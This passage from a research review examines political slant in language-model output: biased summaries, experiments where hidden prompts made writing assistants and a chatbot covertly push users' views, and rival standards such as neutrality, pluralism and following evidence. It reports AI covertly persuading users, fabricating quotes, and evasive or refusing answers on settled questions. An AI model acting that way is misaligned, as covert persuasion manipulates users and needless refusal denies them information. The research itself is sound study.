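A summary is usually milder than the original article, whichever side the article took, but summarising also shifts the overall balance of coverage. Among the original articles, about 5.0 criticised Republicans for each one that favoured them. Among the summaries, the ratio was about 6.6, excluding the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side. Readers who support the Republicans therefore lose a larger share of the favourable coverage than of the criticism.

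Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the original articles express their stance, so it doesn't prove that the browsers favour one party. For example, if criticism of Republicans mostly consists of reported events and praise mostly consists of adjectives, any short summary will keep more of the criticism.

The reductions may also look larger than they are. GPT-5.2 rated the slant of both articles and summaries, and it agreed with human ratings of ideological bias 80% of the time. If it wrongly labelled a neutral article as slanted, a neutral summary would count as a reduction in slant.

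The choice of browser also matters. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

Authors and readers don't always want less slant. The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, and 78.0% of the most engaging articles got a less engaging summary. For a columnist, this is a fidelity error she can't correct, because the browser rewrites her work after publication. Readers may find the summary easier to take in, but they lose signs of how urgent the writer thought the matter was.

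Models can add a slant when they summarise several articles together. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave open models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles. Between 49.5 and 56.4% of the summaries by Llama 3 models leaned right, depending on the model, compared with the third expected from an unbiased model. The smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, but the largest leaned towards the centre-right. Llama and Qwen models had both been closer to Democratic voters in IssueBench, so a model's stance in essays does not reliably predict how it will slant a summary. This matters because 35% of people who use chatbots for news say they do so to compile stories from different outlets.

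### The people written about

The people a story is about have the least control over it. They can't steer the draft, and they usually can't know that a model wrote it. Few studies measure the effects on them.

The clearest evidence of harm concerns factual errors rather than slant. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones, and fabricated quotes were among the typical errors. An invented quote can harm the person it names more than the reader. Newspapers that publish AI-generated articles may also do less fact-checking in general, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

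DeepSeek-V3.2 also left names out of its rewrites, which could cause another harm. If a rewrite leaves out the organiser of the march, readers don't hear her account of it. But Johansen and Baumann counted missing names without recording whose side those people were on, so it isn't clear whether people with less power are left out more often.

For some groups, the headline may be the part of a news report that matters most. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* used Donald Trump's claim that Haitian migrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, as a test case for AI-written headlines. An accurate report on the debate where he made the claim could be headlined "Trump says migrants are eating pets" or "Trump repeats unsupported claim about Haitian residents". Both are true, but someone who reads only the first may come away believing the claim, which would harm Haitian families in Springfield.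 To measure that harm, researchers would have to show people AI-written and human-written headlines for the same report and ask them what they believe about Springfield's Haitian residents.

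## Does writing with a slanted model change what people believe?

Writing with a slanted model can change people's opinions, at least for a short time. In the best experiments, people who wrote an essay with deliberately slanted suggestions moved almost half a point towards the model's side on a five-point scale. But a chatbot that inserted one-sided arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks had about a tenth of that effect.

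If users' opinions move towards a model's, the measured gap shrinks while the model's influence grows. Suppose a model's centre is at +0.5 and its users' average preference is 0. If using the model moves everyone 0.2 towards the police side, the gap measured afterwards will be 0.3 instead of 0.5, although the model has not changed.

### Essays written with slanted suggestions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment of this kind. In it, 1,506 Americans each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others got suggestions from GPT-3, which hidden prompts had slanted for or against social media. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Critical suggestions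 moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on a total of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. While one group typed, GPT-3.5 offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without any help. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

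The scale ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". People who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than the control group. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain the whole shift. But people may skim a list faster than a suggestion that interrupts their own sentence, so some of the difference could come from attention rather than writing.

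About 30% of the people given suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people come to believe the words they accept. These people may have paraphrased the suggestions or thought about the issue in the model's terms. However, they chose not to accept any suggestions, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the full groups.

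The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could measure how each person's opinion changed. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and the model completing the sentence with a constitutional argument for abolishing the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not.

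Few participants seemed to notice the slant. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". That wording may exaggerate how many missed the slant, because someone can find an argument reasonable and still see that it is one-sided. However, most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Dolan reports three explanations that the experiments can't tell apart:

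- People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, to avoid feeling inconsistent.
- They may work out what they think by looking at what they wrote.
- The model's arguments may simply be the ones that come to mind most easily when the survey starts.

If the last explanation is right, the effect should fade quickly. A lasting change is more plausible under the other two, especially if a writer publishes the text under her own name.

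### Prior views and party

People are more likely to notice a slant they disagree with. In the social media experiment, 30% of participants who disagreed with the model's slant said the suggestions were not balanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it. Those who disagreed also accepted fewer suggestions. The people whose views would have to change most are therefore more likely to resist a slant, but most of those in the experiment still didn't call the suggestions unbalanced.

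A slanted model can also move people away from their party's position. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Republicans who talked to a liberal-biased model supported a conservative position less than those who talked to a neutral one. A conservative-biased model had no detectable effect on Republicans, probably because they already agreed with it. If this pattern is general, a left-leaning model will change conservatives' opinions more than progressives', and the gap between the model's output and users' views will shrink most for the group it represents worst. But the liberal-biased model did not raise support on other topics in either party, so the effect was not consistent.

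### Why warnings failed for writers

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in participants' views.

Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that developers or others can prompt models to persuade and that the information may be selective. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would argue made no significant further difference.

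*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more partisan warning, which told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The study used ChatGPT to try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw it, a 28% smaller drop. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more with the model.

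The difference may arise because someone in a conversation can answer an argument she distrusts, while a suggestion in a text editor appears as the rest of her own sentence. If people work out their opinions from what they have written, learning afterwards that a phrase came from a biased model may also come too late to change their minds. To test this, researchers would have to give the same warning to people who write with a model and people who talk to one.

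The difference could also be smaller than it looks. The second co-writing experiment split its 1,097 participants among several groups, so it might have missed a 28% reduction, though a 50% reduction would have been easier to detect.

Labeling a text only as AI-generated seems to be of little use. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make policy messages less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels. The label identifies the message's source but gives readers no reason to think the message leaves something out.

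### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial product and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 participants were randomly assigned to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the subject fitted naturally.

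The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
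| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7 points). The result on the full set of questions (0.034) is only just distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. They had chosen basic income partly because it is easy to bring up when people talk about work or money. Abortion came up in only 0.04%.

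The rarity of the chatbot's arguments only partly explains the small average effect. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate of about 0.07 standard deviations for the people the argument reached, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities for such arguments heard more than twice as many as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a discussion of the issue itself.

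Even with this restrained approach, the people the chatbot tried to persuade were slightly more likely than the control group to call it biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### Which experiment is closest to ordinary use?

Writing one essay with slanted suggestions shifted people's views by almost 0.5 on a five-point scale. That is about the same as the shift from one openly persuasive conversation (0.49) and ten times the shift from eight weeks of covert argument. The comparison is rough because the issues and questions differ, but the gap between essay writing and covert argument fits what people did in each case. An essay writer has to think about the issue for several minutes and take a position, while someone who asks a chatbot about her budget can skip a sentence about basic income in the reply.

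The eight-week experiment is closer to most people's everyday use, because users decided what to talk about. It probably still overstates how often they would encounter political arguments, since the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. The essay experiments are closer to the journalist's use, because she writes about contested subjects with the model and encounters its slant whenever she asks for a draft. Reporters in newsrooms that draft with AI are in the same position every day.

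The essay experiments, however, used a much stronger slant than she would normally face. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, and 86% of the full sentences their model suggested supported the intended side. Current models often write balanced texts when they have enough room, as ChatGPT did on most proposals in the Swedish election study. But an ordinary model could come close to the experimental slant on some issues, since GPT-4o-mini usually took one side on about half of those in IssueBench.

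### Models without instructions to persuade

Two experiments used commercial models as they are. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed a policy issue with a model and moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position. This average is misleading for ordinary use because it combines models that were told to argue one side with models that were not. The instructions moved opinions by more than 10 points relative to ordinary conversations. The researchers detected no effect from models without these instructions, and their results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

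*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that ordinary conversations with models change people's opinions. In the study, 4,088 Americans used six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, to discuss either one of 12 policy topics or, as a control, travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10, although some of that is the normal variation when people answer the same question twice. The shifts were smaller than those in studies that instructed models to persuade.

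The two results are compatible because Aldahoul and colleagues measured movement towards the model's position, while Hewitt and colleagues measured movement in any direction. A conversation can change someone's mind by giving them information, without moving them towards the model's politics. Consistent with this, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens hear from experts on several sides and discuss the issue. The six models also had similar effects, which would be surprising if each were moving users towards its own slant.

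But both experiments used conversations, and the essay experiments suggest that writing influences people more than reading the same arguments does. The most relevant test for the journalist would measure her opinions before and after she writes with an unmodified model. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this test by giving Indian participants suggestions from GPT-4o without a deliberate slant, but their results concern how participants wrote, not what they believed.

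### How long the change lasts

The essay experiments measured opinions in the same session, so they can't show whether the change lasts. The best evidence on duration comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues. Before the main study, they had participants talk with a chatbot that either praised social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, when the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

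In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with a model made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident, even when the model argued for what the person already believed.

Even an effect that fades could matter for someone who uses a model every day, because each new draft might renew it. The weekly surveys in the eight-week study showed no sign of the effect building up, but most participants heard the argument only a few times or never. A reporter who writes with the same model every day would get far more exposure.

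### Effects on an electorate

Mor Naaman, who worked on the essay experiments, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That may be true in a close race, but the experiments measured opinions on issues, not votes, and people's opinions may shift back before they vote.

Chatbots also have few chances to influence how people vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category, including public policy and social issues, made up 5.75%.

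Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt that models are already changing opinion on a large scale, but it can't rule out a small shift. Nobody can compare an election with the same election held without chatbots, and a one-point change would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves voters.

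In the eight-week study, the chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so much of the change in views would cancel out across the group. The study's average therefore also doesn't measure a shift in public opinion. A lean shared by most models would push everyone in the same direction, so even a tiny effect per person could add up, although Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign of such an effect in ordinary conversations.

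A model can also reach voters who never use it, through the posts its users write. In the social media experiment, the slant had a larger effect on what people wrote (about 0.5 standard deviations) than on what they said they believed (about 0.2). A survey of the model's users would miss any effect on other people who read their posts.

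## What should a model's output be matched to?

A gap between a model's output and public opinion is a fault only if the output ought to match public opinion. Developers and researchers have proposed five main things for it to match:

- the population's views, in proportion to how many people hold them
- every reasonable view, in each response
- the views of the person asking
- no view, so that the model stays neutral or declines to answer
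- the evidence, whatever the public thinks

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as the population does. It is Overton pluralistic if each response covers every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully adopts whatever perspective someone specifies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as steering, with the user's own values as the perspective. Neutrality and evidence are different kinds of standard because a model could meet either without representing anyone's opinions.

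### A policy question and a factual question

Suppose one user asks whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and another asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. Both questions divide Democrats from Republicans, but the evidence settles only the second. For illustration, assume that 55% of adults would keep the death penalty and 45% would abolish it, and that 60% blame human activity for warming and 40% blame natural causes.

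| What the output matches | Death penalty | Cause of warming |
|---|---|---|
| The population | 55 users in 100 get a case for keeping it, 45 a case for abolishing it | 60 users in 100 read that humans are the main cause, 40 that nature is |
| Every reasonable view | Every user gets both cases | Depends on whether a view is reasonable because many people hold it or because evidence supports it |
| The user | Supporters get a case for keeping it, opponents a case for abolishing it | Users who doubt the human cause get a text that doubts it |
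| No view | A description of the law without a recommendation, or a refusal | A remark that people disagree, or a refusal |
| The evidence | Findings on deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, without a verdict on justice | Humans are the main cause |

No single standard works well for questions about both the death penalty and global warming. Presenting the case for each side suits the death penalty, where people disagree mainly about values, but it can mislead users about warming. Following the evidence answers the question about warming but can't settle the one about the death penalty, because no study of deterrence can show whether a murderer deserves to die. A developer whose users ask both questions needs a combination of standards and a way to tell which kind of question is being asked.

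### Taking sides in proportion to the polls

A model that picks sides in proportion to the polls can leave public opinion unchanged. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the death penalty, the model tells each of them which side to take, and 2% of those advised against their own view change their minds.

| How the model picks a side | Switch to keeping it | Switch to abolishing it | Support afterwards |
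|---|---|---|---|
| Always for keeping it | 90 | 0 | 55.9% |
| 55% for, 45% against | about 50 | about 50 | 55.0% |
| 50% for, 50% against | 45 | 55 | 54.9% |

The 2% persuasion rate is invented, but whatever the rate, advice given in proportion to people's existing views leads equal numbers to switch each way, as long as both sides are equally easy to persuade. A model that always takes the same side moves everyone it persuades towards that side. Even splitting the advice equally slightly favours the minority, because the majority has more people who could switch.

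This stability makes the output worse for individual users. Two users who asked the same question would get opposite advice about half the time, as would one user who asked twice. Users who knew how the model chose its advice would have no reason to follow it. The model would also misinform 40% of users about the cause of warming, because its answers would reproduce the public's mistakes.

The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behaviour, includes a case where a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and announces the result. This is harmless because the user can see that the choice is random, but sampled advice would normally look like a considered judgement.

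Sorensen and colleagues raise two other problems with matching a population. A matched model produces the most common opinions most often, even if they are harmful, although a developer could first exclude unreasonable ones. For many open-ended requests, nobody has data on how the population would respond. Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before running it, and is a poor standard for a model that gives advice.

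Current models are much closer to the fixed stance. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on more than 2,200 everyday dilemmas involving traits such as empathy and assertiveness. The models were told to recommend one course of action, and ten people also chose an action in each dilemma. Where the people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers still agreed more than 91% of the time on average. Single answers from ten different models agreed more than 83% of the time, so switching models would rarely have given a user different advice.

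The dilemmas weren't political, and the instruction to choose ruled out a balanced answer. But the same problem arises whenever a user insists on a recommendation. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that users value consistency, yet a model that consistently takes one side of a divisive question nudges millions of people the same way. They don't recommend sampling from public opinion, and they leave open what a model should do instead.

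Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test in which models had to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 election races. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT named the Democrat in 97%, so neither matched US voters. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

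### Covering every reasonable view

If a model shows every user the arguments for and against the death penalty, it neither gives different users opposite advice nor pushes them all in one direction. It also needs no information about their politics. Sorensen and colleagues add that weighing several views encourages people to deliberate instead of judging on impulse.

Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, then polling people on which answers are reasonable and setting a minimum level of support. If 40% of adults blame natural causes for warming, this method could admit their view even though the evidence is against it. A developer could screen out such views by hand, but then the developer would be deciding which views are reasonable.

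Including too many views creates false balance, in which a weak claim appears as credible as a strong one. One remedy is to state how much support or evidence each view has, though Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models were bad at expressing certainty. A headline also has room for only one angle, and a long list of perspectives can overwhelm the reader.

A developer who penalizes unbalanced answers could end up with a model that says very little about politics. American broadcasting once had a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*. From 1949, it required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe that broadcasters responded by avoiding controversial subjects. The government repealed the doctrine in 1987, partly because Americans by then had many more sources of news.

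### Matching the user

A draft that the journalist will publish under her own name should express her view, and the fidelity error measures how far it falls short. Matching the user also gives developers less power over what people write. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models should follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity as they see it. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

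This argument is strongest for writing tasks. Someone who asks what causes warming wants to learn the answer, and a text that repeats her existing belief doesn't help her. Even for writing tasks, a developer has to decide which perspectives a model's output may express. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of what a developer might exclude.

It is also unclear how many people want a model that agrees with them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, cite studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. But in the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality. Partisans rated answers that favoured their own side more highly than other people did, but still below the unslanted ones. The participants were judging answers to set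 questions, and might want something different when using a model to write a letter to their senator.

A user's immediate wishes can also conflict with what she would want after more thought. Under new guidance quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model may point out information or consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. The model would therefore tell the journalist that the draft leaves out the police account, and would keep it out if she still wants it omitted.

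### Neutrality and the argument that it is impossible

The case for neutrality rests on respect for people's autonomy and on uncertainty about who is right. Reasonable people disagree about the death penalty, and a company that serves all of them has no special authority to settle the matter. Fisher and colleagues accept these reasons but argue that complete neutrality is impossible. They give several arguments:

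- The ideal of neutrality already favours some values, such as tolerance and civility.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Taking no position helps whichever side is stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
- Models learn from biased texts and biased raters. Their answers also vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

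The argument about training shows only that neutrality is hard to achieve with current methods. The claim that inaction helps the stronger side assumes that neutrality means having no effect on the outcome. A referee who applies the same rules to both teams is neutral in another sense, even though the better team usually wins. But someone still has to write the rules, and a rule to describe existing law without comment suits people who like existing law.

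Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do it. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The table shows which of five qualities they judge each method to lack: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (users' control over what they get).

| Method | What happens | What it lacks |
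|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | It gives related information but no direct answer | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels the bias in an answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whatever it knows about the user | User agency |
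| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares her leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | The models on the market differ from each other | Safety, clarity |

The list includes both covering every reasonable view and matching the user, which conflict when a supporter of the death penalty asks the model's opinion of it. Bruinsma and colleagues note that neutrality has competing and sometimes incompatible meanings. A company that promises a neutral model has therefore promised little until it explains which meaning it intends.

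Declining to answer is the easiest version to recognise, but it has serious drawbacks. A refusal can prevent people in a minority from learning their rights. If a model refuses requests from one side more often than the other, the refusals create a bias. Avoiding a question can also favour one side by accident. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. A model that only reports the current share may seem to endorse it.

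If models differed in their leanings, people could choose among them, much as they choose newspapers. But users have little such choice at present, given how closely the ten models in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues agreed.

Hall's work suggests a practical reply to the claim that there is no neutral point. Readers from both parties can judge whether a text is slanted, and a developer can revise it until neither side sees much slant. This requires some agreement among readers but no theory of the political centre. But neutrality then depends on who the readers are, so a text that satisfies Americans could still look slanted in Sweden. The method can also conflict with the truth if one party's voters see a slant in an accurate statement about global warming.

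### Following the evidence

Hall argues that models should state a conclusion when the evidence for it is overwhelming. He gives an example of excessive neutrality from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem, but a general instruction to be neutral would encourage similar answers.

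A model that follows the evidence can look partisan. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so treating them equally could require a model to include misinformation. If one party's supporters hold more false beliefs on a subject, an accurate model will disagree with them more often. That disagreement would count as a directional bias in a comparison with public opinion.

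The standard also gives great influence to whoever decides that a question is settled. Hall calls this decision enormously difficult and doesn't want a small group of experts to make it for every model. He recommends that developers explain publicly when a model defaults to neutrality, when it asserts a conclusion, and how it handles uncertainty. Outsiders could then challenge a developer's decisions, such as treating the deterrent effect of executions as settled.

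### Which population counts

Matching a model's output to a population requires choosing which population to match. Covering the range of reasonable answers requires the same choice if public support decides what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general product such as ChatGPT, but they do not answer the question.

Matching a model's output to the views of a country's adults is easiest to justify when the output could affect an election, because they all live with the result, including those who never use a chatbot. For questions of style or convenience, there is a better case for matching the views of the company's users. But current users don't include people who gave up on the model, and the model may have influenced the views of those who stayed.

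For a product with users in many countries, a single worldwide distribution would be a strange standard. Only about one in twenty of the world's adults is American, so other countries' views would almost entirely determine what Americans read about their own gun laws. Counting every country equally would give Iceland as much weight as India. Matching output to the views of each country's own population makes more sense for national policy, but it doesn't help with questions that cross borders, such as refugees or carbon emissions.

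Even within one country, people may disagree about whose views belong in the reasonable range. Bruinsma and colleagues write that the growing importance of the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing populist party, has sharpened the division between acceptable and unacceptable parties in Swedish politics. A developer who limited the reasonable range to the views of parties that all the others accept would be taking a side in that dispute.

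Minority views sometimes deserve more than a proportional share of a model's output. In a 400-word article that divided its space by popularity, a view held by 3% of adults would get 12 words, too few to explain it. A minority may also have far more at stake. A ban on religious methods of slaughter would affect observant Jews and Muslims much more than other people, but their answers would get the same weight in a poll as anyone else's. A model with slightly too wide a range of outputs can also produce greater welfare than an accurate one, which is another reason to make room for unusual preferences.

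If rarity alone earned a view extra space, every fringe theory would qualify. A better rule would give a minority view enough space to be understood when its supporters have a particular stake in the issue or good evidence, and would require the output to include how many people hold it. This corrects the narrowing of views without misleading readers about public opinion.

### What OpenAI has chosen

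OpenAI combines several of the five standards. Under the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a model answering factual questions should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. On request, it should argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion. The examples include a case for limiting buildings to three storeys and an argument that Stalin was a good leader.

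That edition also told models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria conflict on the cause of global warming, where many people accept a claim that has little evidence behind it. The separate rule for factual questions resolves that case, but a policy question that depends partly on disputed facts would be harder. OpenAI also argued that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is not neutral, because avoiding it implicitly endorses the status quo.

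OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports new guidance on how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants, which brings the rules somewhat closer to matching the user. But Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that models should still approach questions objectively unless someone asks them to take a side, and shouldn't tell people what they want to hear. Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

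The company's political bias evaluation, from October 2025, applies the same approach. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model then scores the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying her charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when she hasn't asked for one side
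- refusing a political question without a valid reason

None of these faults involves a comparison with public opinion. A model could therefore get an excellent score while giving two views equal space on an issue where 90% of people agree. The evaluation tests whether the model follows the Model Spec's standard for treating viewpoints, so it can't show whether that standard is the right one.

### What Anthropic has chosen

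Anthropic's evaluation of even-handedness tests whether a model engages equally well with requests from opposing sides. This combines matching the user with fairness between users, because supporters and opponents of the death penalty should both get a good essay if they ask for one.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded 250 prompts that Claude had also graded. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a response might be acceptable if a company wants neutrality but is a failure if it wants to serve both sides equally, so the company needs to define its goal carefully.

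In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic takes a similar position to OpenAI's on facts and values. It asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, to avoid volunteering opinions on divisive political issues, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies mainly on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. This difference could matter in cases that no rule anticipates, but the two companies largely agree on what a model's output should match.

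### What xAI and the US government have chosen

xAI's stated aims combine neutrality with following the evidence. Its instruction to Grok called for a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint, and Hall reports that Musk vowed to make Grok politically neutral. Hall also points to hasty changes after which Grok expressed extreme views that few Americans would consider neutral. The two aims can also conflict with each other, since a model that reports the evidence on warming will displease one party more than the other.

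President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, has the same two aims. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model can therefore argue one side if the user asks it to.

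The neutrality principle depends on the developer's intentions, which Fisher and colleagues think cannot be fully established. It would also miss an unintended lean, such as one that comes from the source texts. And the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its definition of neutrality takes a position on a question that divides the parties.

Hall objected in 2025 that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. That December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to request documents from vendors, such as descriptions of a model and its acceptable uses. These documents can show how a vendor approached the problem, but they don't give agencies a common measure of bias. The rules cover what the government buys, not the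 chatbots the public uses, although a company that sells to both may find it easier to train one model for everyone.

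## What reduces the gap, now and across generations of models?

Texts that people write with a generative model can become training data for later models. These texts vary less than the preferences of the people who wrote them, so each new model could learn a narrower picture of the public than the one before it. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization "death spiral" and study when it happens and what would stop it.

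### Models that learn from their users' texts

In their retraining loop, the first model represents the public perfectly. Users accept its default output or steer it, as in the single-period model. The distribution of the texts they produce then serves as the next model's estimate of the distribution of preferences, and the cycle repeats. People's preferences never change, but the texts become less varied even if every model learns without error, because users keep accepting drafts that are close enough to what they want.

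In the worked example with λ = 1, 61% of the first round's texts are identical to the default. The rest form two humps, one on each side, because only people some distance from the centre steer. The next model pulls unusual requests towards the nearest hump, so public writing could cluster around a few standard positions. The humps preserve some variety, but in the simulations the variance still falls over the rounds.

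The long-run outcome depends on how far the most unusual preferences are from the centre. Castro and colleagues prove this for symmetric populations in which everyone uses the model. All texts become identical after a finite number of rounds if every preference lies within some fixed distance of the centre, but not if there is no such limit.

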